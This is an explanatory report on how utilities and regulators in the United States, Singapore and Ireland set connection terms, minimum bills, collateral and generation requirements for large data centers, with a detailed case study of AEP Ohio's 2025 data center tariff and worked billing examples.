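# Grid connection terms and large-load tariffs as leverage over AI data centers

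## How a data center gets power and who sets the terms

A data center that trains or runs AI systems can draw as much electricity as a small city, and most data centers cannot run until a utility connects them to the grid. Utilities and governments now attach conditions to that connection, such as minimum bills, deposits, disclosure of a company's other plans, and consent to lose power in an emergency. Many of these conditions are in a tariff, the published rates and terms of service that a regulator has approved for a class of customers. Others are in an individual customer's contract to connect to the grid. The studies, agreements and construction behind that contract are called interconnection.

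A "large load" is a customer whose demand exceeds a threshold set in law or in a tariff. The threshold is 25 megawatts (MW) for the utility AEP Ohio and 75 MW in Texas. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission and wholesale electricity, proposed 50 MW in its *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026). A gigawatt (1,000 MW) can supply about 750,000 American homes, according to *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up* (Osmonbekov, 2026), so a 100 MW data center uses as much power as about 75,000 homes. Osmonbekov also cites a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory projection that data centers will consume nearly 12% of US electricity by 2030, close to six times their share in 2018.

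### From first request to energization

A developer that wants 100 MW at a single site first contacts the local utility. Customers above roughly 20 MW normally connect directly to the high-voltage transmission system, according to *Understanding Large Load Interconnection*, a guide from the energy nonprofit RMI. The utility and the developer therefore apply together to the transmission owner, which may be the utility itself. They specify the location, the megawatts, the voltage and the date the developer wants power. The developer often pays a study fee, and the project joins the interconnection queue, the list of projects waiting for study or approval.

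The transmission owner then runs three studies, each more detailed than the last. The feasibility study relies on engineering judgment and gives the developer a rough price and date. In the system impact study, the most important of the three, engineers add the 100 MW to a computer model of the grid, simulate difficult hours (a summer peak, a winter peak, a spring day with little demand) and look for violations of national reliability standards. They design an upgrade to fix each violation, sometimes on lines far from the site. In the facilities study, they turn these upgrades into construction plans with firmer prices.

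After each study, the developer can continue or leave the queue. If it continues after the last study, it signs an interconnection agreement, often with a large financial security. The utility then builds its side, the developer builds the electrical works on the site, and the site energizes after final tests. *Questions and Answers About the Large Load Interconnection Process* (2025), a guide from ERCOT, which operates the grid that serves most of Texas, lists reasons a customer may be unable to energize its whole load, here 100 MW, on the date it requested.

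The developer decides whether to proceed, and the transmission owner decides nearly everything else: what to model, which upgrades the project needs, and often who goes first. Utilities historically handled all such connections themselves, whatever their size, according to the Energy Systems Integration Group, a technical nonprofit (ESIG, 2026). *Speed to Power*, a review for Berkeley Lab by Kahrl and Frick (2026), found that only three regional grid operators had their own connection process for large loads: those of Texas, New York and the central United States. Dominion Energy, which serves the world's largest cluster of data centers in northern Virginia, used to manage requests without a formal queue. In November 2025, Virginia's regulator ordered the company to explain its queue, according to *Dominion prepares for 70,000 MW in data center demand* (JoJack, 2026).

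How long this takes depends mostly on construction. Kahrl and Frick report that American Transmission Company estimates 6 to 18 months for planning and study, then another 18 to 60 months if the project needs a line extension. Added together, those ranges mean the 100 MW project would take two to six and a half years from its request. The utility National Grid tells large customers in New York to expect more than two years for engineering and construction alone. Howland (2026) reported in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* that PJM, the grid operator for a region from New Jersey to Illinois, proposed in November 2026 to study large loads and new power plants together in a single one-year review. That would shorten the study stage but not the construction that follows.

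In this process, the transmission owner does not check whether the region has enough power plants to serve the new customer. Utilities and markets handle that separately, so a project can pass every study and still lack a secure supply. The transmission owner also does not set the customer's rates, which are a matter for regulators.

### Energy, demand and the minimum bill

Once the site has power, its monthly bill has two main parts. The energy charge covers the electricity itself, at a price per kilowatt-hour (kWh). The demand charge covers the capacity that the utility has to keep ready, at a price per kilowatt (kW) of the customer's highest draw in the month. A factory that draws 10 MW all day uses the same energy as one that draws 240 MW for one hour, but the second needs 24 times as much capacity.

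Suppose a utility charges 5 cents per kWh for energy and $10 per kW each month for demand. A data center reserves 100 MW but draws a steady 40 MW. In a 730-hour month, it uses 29.2 million kWh and owes $1.46 million for energy. It also owes a demand charge of $400,000, based on the 40,000 kW it drew, although the utility built for 100,000 kW.

A minimum demand charge covers much of that gap. The customer reserves a maximum demand by contract, its contract capacity, and pays for a set share of it even when it draws less:

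**monthly demand charge = charge per kW × the larger of (measured demand) and (minimum share × contract capacity)**

The minimum share in AEP Ohio's tariff is 85%, according to EPRI's *Regulatory, Policy, and Technology Trends Digest* (2025), a bulletin from the power industry's research institute. The data center above would pay for at least 85,000 kW, or $850,000 a month, even if the building were empty. That is more than twice what its measured demand would have cost. If it drew 95 MW, it would pay for its measured demand instead, or $950,000. The minimum applies only to the capacity charge, and the energy charge still follows actual use. Reserving 100 MW and using 40 MW adds $5.4 million a year to the bill, which gives developers a reason to request the capacity they expect to use.

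### Stranded costs and duplicate requests

Utilities want such minimums because they spend the money first. According to RMI, the customer usually pays in full for its own link to the grid, such as a short line, a transformer or a substation bay. The cost of network upgrades, which strengthen the wider grid to carry the new load, typically goes into the rates of everyone the transmission provider serves.

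Suppose the utility spends $90 million on network upgrades for the 100 MW project. Ignoring interest and profit, the minimum demand charge of $10.2 million a year would repay that in about nine years if all of it went toward the upgrades. If the developer cancels just after the utility finishes building, the $90 million becomes a stranded cost, the cost of grid equipment built for a customer who never arrives or leaves early. If the regulator lets the utility recover it from 300,000 remaining customers, each pays $300. If the utility held $50 million in collateral (cash, a letter of credit or a guarantee that it can claim if the customer defaults or leaves), it would need only $133 from each remaining customer.

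The simplest case is a customer who cancels outright, but Kahrl and Frick also count customers who arrive late, use less than they reserved, or close soon after opening. Even a project that arrives in full can raise other people's bills for a while, because upgrade costs may enter rates before the new customer starts paying. But if a stranded substation is in a crowded area, another customer may soon use it, making the loss smaller than calculated above.

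The risk grows when utilities cannot tell which projects are real. A developer with one project often applies to several utilities, or several times to the same one, because few utilities publish how long connections take or what they cost, and the developer cannot know where power will come soonest. Applying also costs little compared with building. One step in National Grid's New York process, for example, requires a $150,000 deposit. A developer that applies to three utilities can pick the one offering the earliest date and drop the other two applications. But if each utility plans for 100 MW, the region prepares for 300 MW of demand and gets only 100 MW.

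Dominion told its regulator in February 2026 that it had requests for about 70,000 MW, nearly three times its record demand, and that about ten more requests arrived each month. In Texas, proposals passed 438,000 MW in June 2026, but ERCOT had counted only 5,900 MW of large loads in operation that spring, according to Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test*. Duplicate requests explain only part of such gaps, since many of the projects are still at an early stage.

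Planners respond by discounting the requested demand and asking applicants about duplicate requests. In the middle case of its 2025 forecast, California's energy commission proposed to count 70% of the demand of data centers with a signed service agreement, 33% of those with an active application and none of those that had only inquired. AEP's Texas utility asks applicants to disclose overlapping requests. But Kahrl and Frick write that duplicates are often hard to identify, and they find little evidence so far on how these disclosures might improve the connection process itself.

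### Who regulates what

In the United States, state and federal regulators share authority over these terms. State public utility commissions approve the rates and terms on which utilities sell to final customers, including most data centers. FERC regulates wholesale sales and interstate transmission. Regional grid operators such as PJM, which are not regulators, run the transmission system and the wholesale markets across several states under tariffs that FERC must accept.

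Federal and state regulators both help decide who pays for a network upgrade. FERC approves the method for dividing the cost among transmission owners, who pass it on to local utilities. Each state commission then decides how to divide the local utility's share among households, shops, factories and any separate class for data centers. A state can therefore protect households from the cost of serving a nearby data center, but it has much less say over costs that reach its utilities from elsewhere in the region.

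The boundary between state and federal authority is contested because a data center may buy its power at retail under state rules but connect to transmission lines under federal ones. In its June 2026 orders to the regional operators, FERC relied on its existing power over transmission service and its costs. It claimed no new authority over the connection of large loads, according to the law firm White & Case's *FERC orders grid operators to promptly revise or justify interconnection rules*. In October, FERC rejected most of a PJM plan to curtail large loads (order them to use less power) if they had no matching new generation. Howland (2026) reported in *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* that the commission saw the plan as an intrusion on state jurisdiction.

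Texas is the exception because the ERCOT grid has only limited ties to its neighbors and lies largely outside FERC's jurisdiction. The state legislature and the Public Utility Commission of Texas (PUCT) can therefore write terms for connection, transmission and retail service together, which no state inside PJM can do.

### Three legal duties

A utility with a monopoly over its territory must supply anyone there who accepts the approved terms and pays, because a customer it turned away would have nowhere else to go. This duty to serve does not guarantee a connection date. Utilities generally do not connect customers they cannot reliably serve, the consultant Rob Gramlich told Osmonbekov, so in practice a shortage of capacity means a wait. When a data center buys power in the wholesale market, the utility only has to provide adequate wires, and the customer must find its own generation. PJM's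 market monitor, an independent watchdog, asked FERC to establish that PJM could reject large loads outright. FERC denied the complaint and pointed to other proceedings on the same problems, RTO Insider reported.

Rates and terms must also be "just and reasonable". The Federal Power Act uses that phrase, and state utility laws have similar wording. No formula defines the standard, but broadly, the utility may recover its prudent costs and a fair return, and customers should pay no more than that. A gap in a tariff can also violate the standard. In June 2026 FERC found that PJM's tariff "appears to be unjust, unreasonable, or unduly discriminatory or preferential" because it lacked, among other things, clear study procedures for large loads and an agreement to recover upgrade costs. PJM had 60 days to defend the tariff or explain how it would fix it.

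The ban on undue discrimination requires a utility to treat similar customers alike, but the utility may treat customers differently if it can point to a relevant difference between them, usually in the cost or risk of serving them. When AEP Ohio proposed a tariff for data centers alone, data center companies backed a rival version that would have applied to every industry. Ohio's commission chose the narrower tariff in 2025, reasoning that data centers bring "a different type of risk, as well as an increased amount of risk". FERC was less favorable to the PJM plan of 2026 because it thought that singling out large loads without new generation might be discriminatory. A condition with no link to the cost or reliability of electric service would be harder to defend than either the Ohio tariff or the PJM plan.

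### Why waiting gives the supplier leverage

Within those limits, the supplier has leverage because developers want power sooner than they can often get it. Kathryn Burke, an insurance executive, told Osmonbekov that developers typically ask for power within two years, and that she expects 50 to 60% of data center projects to miss the one-to-two-year window companies hope for. In KPMG's 2026 survey of 100 senior leaders in power, technology and data centers, nearly half reported waits of three to four years. The wait can be longer where data centers cluster. Dominion warned in 2024 that sites needing more than 100 MW could wait up to seven years, compared with the previously usual three to four (Bloomberg, 2024).

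A finished data center earns nothing until it has power, and its developer has usually already raised the money. The developer can try another utility's queue or build its own power plant, but both also take time. It therefore has good reason to accept a minimum bill or a large deposit if the alternative is waiting another year for a connection.

A customer can also connect before the utility has finished the network upgrades by agreeing to curtailment until they are ready, an arrangement Kahrl and Frick call provisional service. SPP, the central US grid operator, proposed a version in which customers would move to uninterrupted service within five years. Under such terms, the developer's 100 MW project could run most of the time during the upgrades, but someone else would decide when it had to stop.

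## Singapore and Ireland: rationed power and wider conditions, 2019 to 2026

Singapore and Ireland restricted data centers' access to power before most American utilities had special terms for large loads, and they imposed conditions that went well beyond recovering costs. Singapore stopped new projects in 2019 and later awarded capacity to the companies whose plans it preferred. Ireland's regulator told grid operators in 2021 to screen data centers by location and by their ability to generate power. Since December 2025, new data centers in Ireland have had to provide both a power plant and a supply of renewable energy.

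### Singapore's pause and the pilot of 2022

Singapore stopped accepting new data centers in 2019, although companies already authorized to build could still do so, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Singapore selects Equinix, Microsoft, AirTrunk, and GDS for 80MW data center trial*. In early 2022, senior minister of state Janil Puthucheary said that greener data centers would let the country meet its Paris Agreement commitments and still support its digital economy. The government would therefore accept new data centers again through a competition that favored efficient designs, according to Mingtiandi's *Singapore confirms data centre permit process will kick off next quarter*.

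The Economic Development Board (EDB), which recruits investors, and the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which oversees the digital sector, ran this pilot from July 2022. EDB's *Four data centre proposals selected as part of pilot data centre* lists what they looked for: advanced technology for energy efficiency and decarbonization, better international connectivity, and a significant contribution to the economy. The agencies received more than 20 proposals. In July 2023 they provisionally awarded about 80 MW to Equinix and Microsoft of the United States, GDS of China, and a consortium of Australia's AirTrunk and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. IMDA's *Call for Application* confirms that they later finalized all four awards.

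EDB said the winners were "best able to meet our desired outcomes holistically", which gave losing bidders little guidance on what to change.

### The second call

After the pilot, the agencies said they aimed to allocate more capacity within 12 to 18 months, according to Mingtiandi's *Singapore picks AirTrunk, Equinix, GDS and Microsoft in data centre pilot programme*. They launched the next call on December 1, 2025, more than 28 months later, and offered at least 200 MW. Under the technical requirements in EDB's *Launch of Second Data Centre* (2025), at least half of the new capacity must run on approved green sources, such as biomethane, low-carbon hydrogen or ammonia, or solar panels built into the walls. A data center running at full computing load must also have a power usage effectiveness of 1.25 or better. This is the site's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment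 uses, so cooling and other overheads may use at most 25 kWh for every 100 kWh that reaches the computers.

Other requirements had little to do with electricity. Applicants had to state their planned investment and spending, propose activities such as research or training, and explain how they would strengthen Singapore as a "trusted hub" for technologies such as AI. A company could improve its chances of getting power by offering to train local workers. None of the listed requirements concerned how a company trains or tests AI models.

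More than 20 projects again competed for four places. In 2026 the agencies provisionally allocated 50 MW each to Digital Realty, Equinix, Keppel and ST Telemedia Global Data Centres, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The two calls together have released about 280 MW, not enough for three of the 100 MW projects described earlier.

EDB's fact sheet cites no statute, but the government's power appears to come mainly from its control over who may build rather than from a utility's terms of service. JD Supra's *Singapore Announces Data Center Capacity Allocation Call* lists strict planning controls among the limits on the industry. The state also chooses some of the sites. In October 2025 it set aside 20 hectares on Jurong Island, an energy and chemicals hub, for data centers totaling up to 700 MW, according to Mingtiandi's *Singapore launches application process for 200MW of new data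 centres*.

Officials can check the technical promises fairly easily. Each winner must earn the top "Platinum" rating in a government certification scheme for data centers, and meters can show its energy ratio. EDB's fact sheet is vaguer about the economic promises. It describes no annual report on research or training, and no penalty for a company that does less than it proposed. But the agencies first award capacity provisionally, which gives them some leverage until the award is final.

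Developers competed for capacity, but JD Supra reports that Singapore's constraints also led global technology companies to consider alternatives such as Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait. Developers that won capacity still faced a long wait. Equinix expected to open its 20 MW pilot site in early 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Equinix to build 6th data centre in Singapore with 348M investment* (2024), more than four years after the pilot began.

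### Ireland's direction of 2021

In Ireland the shortage centered on Dublin. Around 65 of the country's 70 data centers were in the Dublin area in early 2022, according to RTÉ's *Data centre operators getting to grips with EirGrid's Dublin connection moratorium*. Nationally, data centers' share of electricity demand rose from 5% in 2015 to 21% in 2023, and they accounted for 85% of the growth in demand. These national figures come from the *Review of Large Energy Users Connection Policy* (2025) by the Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU), Ireland's independent energy regulator.

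Before 2021, a developer in a crowded area could offer on-site generation to strengthen its application but did not have to, according to the law firm Philip Lee. The CRU consulted on stricter limits in June 2021. It rejected a formal moratorium as contrary to government policy, and in November it issued a direction to the two grid operators, EirGrid for transmission and ESB Networks for distribution. The direction required them to consider whether a site was in a constrained part of the grid, whether the customer could generate its own power, and whether it could reduce demand on request. They could offer a connection only if this was consistent with the system's needs, as the law firm William Fry explains in *CRU publishes long awaited final policy on data centre connections*.

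Data center companies expected their on-site generators to satisfy this test, but EirGrid treated location as decisive. Just before Christmas 2021, it began telling companies that new sites around Dublin would get no connection until at least 2028. RTÉ reported that the head of IDA Ireland, the state agency that recruits foreign investors, called his counterpart at EirGrid and afterward believed that EirGrid would judge Dublin projects case by case. Early in 2022, EirGrid repeated that these projects would have to wait.

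The halt did not apply to companies that already had agreements. By 2021, EirGrid had agreed to connect data centers likely to need 1,800 MW, and applicants wanted another 2,000 MW, according to The Irish Times' *Future of 30 Irish data centres uncertain as regulators propose curbing development*. EirGrid's *Data Centre Constrained Area Overview* (2026) puts the contracted total at about 2,000 MW by May 2026. Few new contracts seem to have followed the direction, but consumption kept growing as companies used capacity they already held. Data centers reached 22% of national demand in 2024, and the CRU expects 31% by 2034 from existing contracts alone.

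### The connection policy of December 2025

The CRU replaced the 2021 criteria on December 12, 2025. EirGrid published its detailed version of the new criteria in *Data Centre Connection Offer Process and Policy* (2026) the following May, seven weeks after the CRU's deadline. The strictest terms apply to data centers with a contract capacity of at least 10 megavolt-amperes (MVA), roughly 10 MW.

Such a customer must arrange enough new generation or storage to cover its whole contract capacity, either on its site or on the same local network. Because power plants break down, EirGrid counts only part of each plant's maximum output. In the CRU's example, a 30 MVA data center needs a plant of about 34.8 MW. The plant must sell into the wholesale market, and the data center cannot start up or expand before the plant is ready. In the capacity market, which pays generators to be available, a plant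 tied to a data center can bid only for one-year contracts, because the CRU wanted to avoid long commitments to plants whose data centers might never arrive.

The customer must also match at least 80% of its annual demand with new renewable generation in Ireland. It can build the generation itself or sign a contract with a developer, but existing wind farms and projects that receive state support do not count. The customer has six years from energization to reach 80%.

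On the same ratio as the CRU's example, the 100 MW project from earlier would need a plant of about 116 MW. Running constantly, it would use 876,000 megawatt-hours a year and have to match 700,800 of them. If a wind farm produced 35% of its maximum over the year, the developer would need about 229 MW of wind turbines:

**700,800 MWh ÷ (8,760 hours × 0.35) ≈ 229 MW**

The wind farm's reliable contribution counts toward the generation requirement, so the other plant could be somewhat smaller than 116 MW. The developer takes on much of the work of a power company, and in return the data center gets steadier service because it is exempt from mandatory curtailment.

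EirGrid checks much of this before it offers a connection. Directors of the data center company and its suppliers must sign statements that the generation exists or is on the way, and that no other data center is relying on the same megawatts. Developers cannot split a large project into smaller ones to qualify for easier terms. An offer takes about seven and a half months if the associated generators already have connection offers, and up to 18 months if the data center and generators apply together.

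After energization, the customer reports on its renewable supply every year. From the seventh year, EirGrid compares actual renewable output with demand, and if output is below 80% of demand, EirGrid can cut the contract capacity or end the agreement. It can also cut capacity if the power plant performs persistently worse than others of its type. These checks are stronger than any EDB describes for Singapore's economic promises, but the renewable test comes late. A data center that opened in mid-2035 would not begin its first test year until mid-2041. By then, cutting it off might be much harder politically than refusing to connect it would have been.

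### What developers could do under the new rules

The industry group Digital Infrastructure Ireland hoped the policy would end what it called a four-year de facto moratorium, according to the Irish Examiner's *Data centres must get at least 80% of their energy from renewables*. The policy has not done so around Dublin, which EirGrid still considers fully constrained, partly because of the power plants that the policy requires. Every generator adds to the surge of current during a fault, and in Dublin that surge can already exceed what the circuit breakers can safely interrupt. Developers there need a generator to qualify, so they must wait until EirGrid reinforces the local grid enough to accept one.

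EirGrid's initial estimate is that Galway, Limerick and Cork could together take 150 to 300 MW, in most cases from the mid-2030s. In a survey, the company found interest in another 6,000 MW nationwide.

Some developers had already looked beyond Dublin. One American company chose County Mayo because of Dublin's electricity constraints, but it lost its planning permission on climate grounds in September 2026, according to The Irish Times' *Data centre opposed by author Sally Rooney has planning overturned* (2026). Another developer won a court case over a 200 MW project in Ennis, County Clare, and could then seek a connection agreement after more than eight years of preparation, according to Echo Live's *High Court clears way for €1.6bn data centre plan for Co Clare*. Under the new policy, a project that size would need at least twice the load EirGrid thinks any of the three western areas can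 take.

Bringing a generator also moves part of the shortage from electricity to gas. The CRU calculated that 17 planned data centers would use as much gas as 2.6 million homes, and warned that supplies could fall short in extreme cold. The Irish Times' *Data centres in Ireland to get cut-price gas* (2026) describes a plan under which data centers would pay less for gas if they accepted possible interruptions. A company could therefore avoid mandatory curtailment of its electricity but agree to possible interruptions in its gas supply.

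### The legal limits of the Irish policy

Section 34 of the Electricity Regulation Act 1999 gives the CRU the power to direct the grid operators. According to *Data centres*, a briefing on the draft policy by the law firm Arthur Cox, connection policy must not discriminate, and the law limits the reasons for refusing a customer. The CRU therefore presents its conditions as responses to grid constraints, security of supply and national renewable targets.

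Three environmental groups argue that the conditions are too weak. In a High Court case, they contend that the policy would lock Ireland into fossil gas and breaches the Climate Act and the EU's energy efficiency directive, RTÉ reported. The CRU argued that the Climate Act does not let it set connection policy beyond its existing functions, according to TechCentral.ie's *Even when it's not about data centres, it's about data centres*. At the hearing in November 2026, its lawyers said its primary role was to protect security of supply, The Irish Times reported in *Utilities regulator denies that it breached climate legislation with data centre framework* (2026). EirGrid has warned developers that its rules may change depending on the outcome, and that anyone who applies in the meantime does so at their own risk.

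### Selection by merit and the American duty to serve

When two companies in Singapore both meet every technical requirement, officials may give capacity to only one because they prefer its plans for research or training. In Ireland, EirGrid instead processes data centers that meet its criteria on a first come, first served basis, and when two compete for the same capacity, the first to accept an offer has priority. A project that applies earlier can therefore beat one that would be better for the Irish economy.

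An American utility is closer to EirGrid than to Singapore's agencies because it has a duty to serve. It could not ordinarily refuse one data center because another promised more local training. But Ireland's experience suggests that such a duty protects developers less than it seems to when capacity is short. Although the CRU had rejected a moratorium and had to avoid discrimination, Dublin was still closed to new data centers for years because EirGrid judged that the grid could not take them. American utilities can refuse connections for the same reason.

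That makes the Irish conditions easier to copy in the United States than Singapore's, though still not easy. A rule requiring every large data center to bring new generation applies to all of them alike and concerns electricity supply. FERC rejected most of PJM's similar plan partly to protect state authority, so a state commission or legislature would probably have a stronger claim to impose such a rule. Competition between states could still weaken it, because a developer that dislikes one state's terms can build in the next and stay in the same national market. That is easier than moving from Singapore to Johor.

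## AEP Ohio's data center tariff, 2023 to 2026

AEP Ohio, the utility that serves Columbus and its suburbs, stopped signing up new data centers in central Ohio in March 2023. Singapore's government and Ireland's grid operator had imposed similar halts, but AEP Ohio acted without prior approval from its regulator, the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio (PUCO), according to Prabhakar's *Undermining Ohio's Competitive Edge* (2026), a critical brief from the free-market think tank the Buckeye Institute. The halt lasted 28 months, and when it ended, new data centers had to accept stricter terms than any other large customer.

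The commission's final order, which Walmart (2025) filed as an exhibit in a Florida rate case, gives the utility's reasons. Central Ohio has no power plants under the regional grid operator's control, so transmission lines bring in all its electricity. Demand there peaked at about 4,000 MW, of which data centers used 600 MW. AEP Ohio had already signed agreements that would add 4,400 MW by 2030, 4,000 MW of it for data centers. Its planners found that demand of 11,500 MW would overload numerous parts of the grid. AEP Ohio thought it might need one new extra-high-voltage line at that level and three at 14,500 MW. More than 50 customers had pending requests for another 30,000 MW.

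A trade group for retail power suppliers noticed that a long-term forecast AEP Ohio filed in the same month it began the halt showed almost no growth. AEP Ohio replied that it had left out speculative projects to avoid building too much. That is a sensible way to plan a grid, but it meant the company cited the requests as a reason for the halt while leaving them out of its own forecast.

### Two rival settlements

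AEP Ohio applied for a data center tariff in May 2024. The first version would have set a 90% minimum and required data centers to join an emergency demand-reduction program. The parties met seven times without reaching a compromise, then filed two competing settlements.

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and the Data Center Coalition signed the first settlement on October 10, 2024, together with cryptocurrency miners, power suppliers and the energy group of the Ohio Manufacturers' Association (OMA). AEP Ohio signed the second on October 23 with the commission's staff, Walmart, a group of industrial power users, an affordable-energy group and the state's consumer advocate, the Ohio Consumers' Counsel. No data center company signed it. The Consumers' Counsel often opposes AEP Ohio, but it joined this settlement to protect households and small businesses from the cost of new transmission, according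 to its *Data Center Costs*.

| Term | October 10 settlement | October 23 settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Customers covered | Any new load above 50 MW at one site, if AEP Ohio proves a transmission shortage there | New data center load above 25 MW |
| Contract length after ramp-up | 8, 10 or 12 years | 8 years |
| Highest minimum demand | 85%, 80% or 75% of contract capacity, lower for longer contracts | 85% of contract capacity |
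| Early exit | After year 5 with a one-year fee, or after year 7 or 9 of a longer contract with no fee | Five years after ramp-up, with a three-year fee |
| Capacity in the first year | At least 30% of the final amount | At least 50% of the final amount |
| Capacity a customer may pass to another | Up to 50% | Up to 25%, with no payment for the capacity itself |

The two sides were closer on the minimum bill than they implied in their arguments. A customer with a 100 MW contract would have paid for at least 78.75 MW under the eight-year option in the October 10 settlement and 82.5 MW under the October 23 settlement. The sides disagreed much more about which customers the tariff should cover and how much a customer should pay to leave.

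Data center companies argued that strict terms served no purpose where the lines still had spare capacity, and that a 100 MW factory needed the same equipment as a 100 MW data center. AEP Ohio objected that the October 10 settlement never defined what would prove a shortage, and that a problem in one part of the grid can spread to others. It also feared that applying the terms to every industry would drive away factories, which it said created more jobs than data centers.

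Under Ohio practice, the commission asks whether a settlement came from serious bargaining, whether it benefits customers and the public, and whether it violates any important regulatory principle. The Data Center Coalition said the halt had weakened its members' position because they could not get new service while they negotiated. The commission still found both settlements came from serious bargaining. It then had to choose the one with the better terms for customers.

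On July 9, 2025, the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio (PUCO) voted 5-0 to approve the October 23 settlement. The commission made only a minor change, to the collateral rules, according to the law firm Vorys' *Public Utilities Commission of Ohio Authorizes Tariff for AEP Ohio's Data Center*. The VW Independent reported that the commission's main reason for approval was that the settlement protected other customers from the cost of equipment that data centers might underuse. In PUCO's (2025) minutes, one commissioner called the order an answer to "a challenge specific to central Ohio's rapid data center growth". But the tariff covers AEP Ohio's whole territory, including places where nobody had shown a shortage.

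### The terms for new data centers

The tariff took effect on July 23, 2025, and AEP Ohio had to lift the halt. AEP Ohio's tariff book, revised in August 2026, contains the current terms (AEP Ohio, 2026).

AEP Ohio combines the loads of new buildings at one location, so a developer cannot get under the 25 MW threshold by splitting a 60 MW project into three 20 MW buildings. It also combines the loads of larger sites with the same owner when it calculates the minimum. Two unrelated companies with 50 MW each would pay for at least 36.25 MW apiece, or 72.5 MW in total, while a single company that owned both sites would pay for at least 82.5 MW.

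The tariff's minimum charge covers at most 85% of a customer's contract capacity, although most summaries quote 85% as the minimum. A customer pays for at least 15 MW plus 85% of any contract capacity between 25 and 75 MW. Above 75 MW, each additional megawatt raises the minimum by a full megawatt until it reaches 85% of contract capacity, at about 117 MW. Billed demand also cannot fall below 85% of the customer's highest billed demand in the past 11 months.

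The contract covers a ramp-up period of up to four years and at least eight years after that. During ramp-up, the customer must reserve at least 50% of its final capacity in the first year, 65% in the second, 80% in the third and 90% in the fourth, and it pays for at least 85% of what it has reserved. To sign, the customer must name a specific site and own the land or have the exclusive right to use it.

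A customer must also provide collateral equal to half of its minimum charges over the whole contract. A guarantee counts only if it comes from a financially strong parent or affiliate. A customer is exempt if it is rated at least A- by S&P and A3 by Moody's and holds cash worth more than ten times the collateral. The largest technology companies can often meet such tests, but a startup that builds data centers for them may have to tie up money for years.

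The collateral shrinks by one year's minimum charges for each year of service with on-time payments. A separate agreement covers the construction period. According to AEP Ohio's customer summary, *Data Center Tariff*, a developer must repay all of AEP Ohio's construction costs if it cancels its project or delays it by more than 12 months.

A customer can leave early only after five years have passed since the end of its ramp-up, and it must then pay an exit fee equal to 36 months of minimum charges. In the shortest contract the tariff allows, exactly 36 months remain at that point, so leaving costs as much as staying and using no power. The exit option therefore mainly lets the customer end its contract sooner and does little to shorten its financial commitment.

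On-site generation can reduce the commitment from the start. A data center that needs 100 MW and has a 40 MW gas plant can contract for 60 MW, which lowers its minimum from 82.5 MW to 44.75 MW. In return, it must install equipment that instantly cuts 40 MW of demand if the plant fails. If it prefers not to, it can contract for the full 100 MW and still run the plant. These rules do not apply to emergency generators that never run in parallel with the grid.

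AEP Ohio also barred new data centers from a pilot program that lets some customers lower their transmission charges. The program bases each participant's charge on its demand during the grid's single peak hour, so a customer that cuts its demand in that hour can save a great deal.

Before they receive power, operators of portable data centers, including those that mine cryptocurrency, must swear under penalty of perjury that neither they nor their parent or affiliates are affiliated with a foreign adversary. AEP Ohio can disconnect them immediately if it believes in good faith that the statement is false. The company listed this condition among the provisions that protect other customers from interruptions, although it concerns ownership rather than how much power a site uses. A utility tariff can therefore cover more than electricity use, at least when the utility presents the added condition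 as a reliability measure.

The signatories of the losing settlement wanted a separate power supply for very large customers, because a data center that suddenly joined AEP Ohio's default supply could raise the price for everyone on it. The October 23 settlement left this out, but the idea returned in interim rules that the commission approved in August 2026. Under those rules, a data center must give 180 days' notice before it joins the default supply and pay the full cost of a separate power purchase.

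### A 100 MW contract with a 40 MW load

The first section's example used a made-up price of $10 per kW. AEP Ohio's actual transmission charge is $6.74 per kW each month for customers that connect at transmission voltage, and they pay no distribution demand charge. Suppose the same data center, which draws a steady 40 MW on a 100 MW contract, is its owner's only new one in the territory and has finished its ramp-up. Its bill for delivery, without taxes and smaller charges, is:

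| Item | Calculation | Monthly amount |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission demand | 82,500 kW × $6.74 | $556,050 |
| Transmission energy | 29.2 million kWh × 0.04218 cents | $12,317 |
| Fixed charges | $6,800 + $20,000 | $26,800 |
| **Total** | | **$595,167** |

If the customer were billed only for measured demand, the first item would be $269,600. The customer therefore owes a shortfall payment of $286,450 a month, or about $3.4 million a year, for capacity it does not use.

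The customer must also buy the electricity itself. At AEP Ohio's default price for other customers at this voltage, about 8.75 cents per kWh, that would cost around $2.55 million a month. The shortfall payment would then be about 9% of the combined bill, which is significant but hardly ruinous for a building that is 60% empty.

Much of that cost would also have applied before the tariff. A data center that signed before July 2025 pays for at least 60% of its contract capacity, which would be $404,400 a month here. The new terms add $151,650 a month.

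For the collateral, assume a four-year ramp-up and a 12-year contract. The minimum demand is 42.5 MW in the first year, then 55.25, 68 and 76.5 MW, and 82.5 MW in each of the last eight years. At current rates, the minimum demand charges for the whole contract are:

**(42,500 + 55,250 + 68,000 + 76,500 + 8 × 82,500) kW × $6.74 × 12 months ≈ $73.0 million**

Fixed charges bring the total to $76.8 million, so the collateral is $38.4 million. The company would need strong credit ratings and more than $384 million in cash to be exempt. If it pays on time, its collateral falls to zero after seven years, with five years left on the contract.

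The exit fee is 36 × ($556,050 + $26,800), or about $21 million, and the customer cannot use this option until it has completed nine years. If the customer never energizes the site, AEP Ohio can bill it for the full 100 MW, rather than the 82.5 MW it would bill for an energized but empty building. This raises the monthly demand charge from $556,050 to $674,000.

### From 30,000 MW to 5,642 MW

When the tariff took effect, every project waiting in central Ohio had 45 days to request and pay for a formal study. The fee was $10,000 for the smallest projects and $100,000 for those of 100 MW or more. Customers asked for studies of 13,022.7 MW at 36 sites, according to New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts 'right-sized load' as data center pipeline shrinks further*. AEP Ohio then presented the results and the contracts, and customers had 60 days to sign. By February 12, 2026, they had signed for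 5,642 MW, including 4,842 MW in central Ohio.

Requests fell by about 57% when customers had to pay for a study, and the remainder fell by another 57% when customers had to sign a contract. AEP Ohio interprets these drops as a sign that the tariff filtered out speculative projects, as the company had intended.

The first drop fits that explanation well. Even $100,000 is very little compared with the cost of a 100 MW data center, so a developer that would not pay it probably had no firm plan, or had a better one elsewhere. Developers also had to own, lease or have an option on the land, which would have removed projects without a site. The second drop is harder to interpret. Some developers may have lacked customers or financing, but others may have had real projects and rejected the 12-year commitment or the date when AEP Ohio could supply them.

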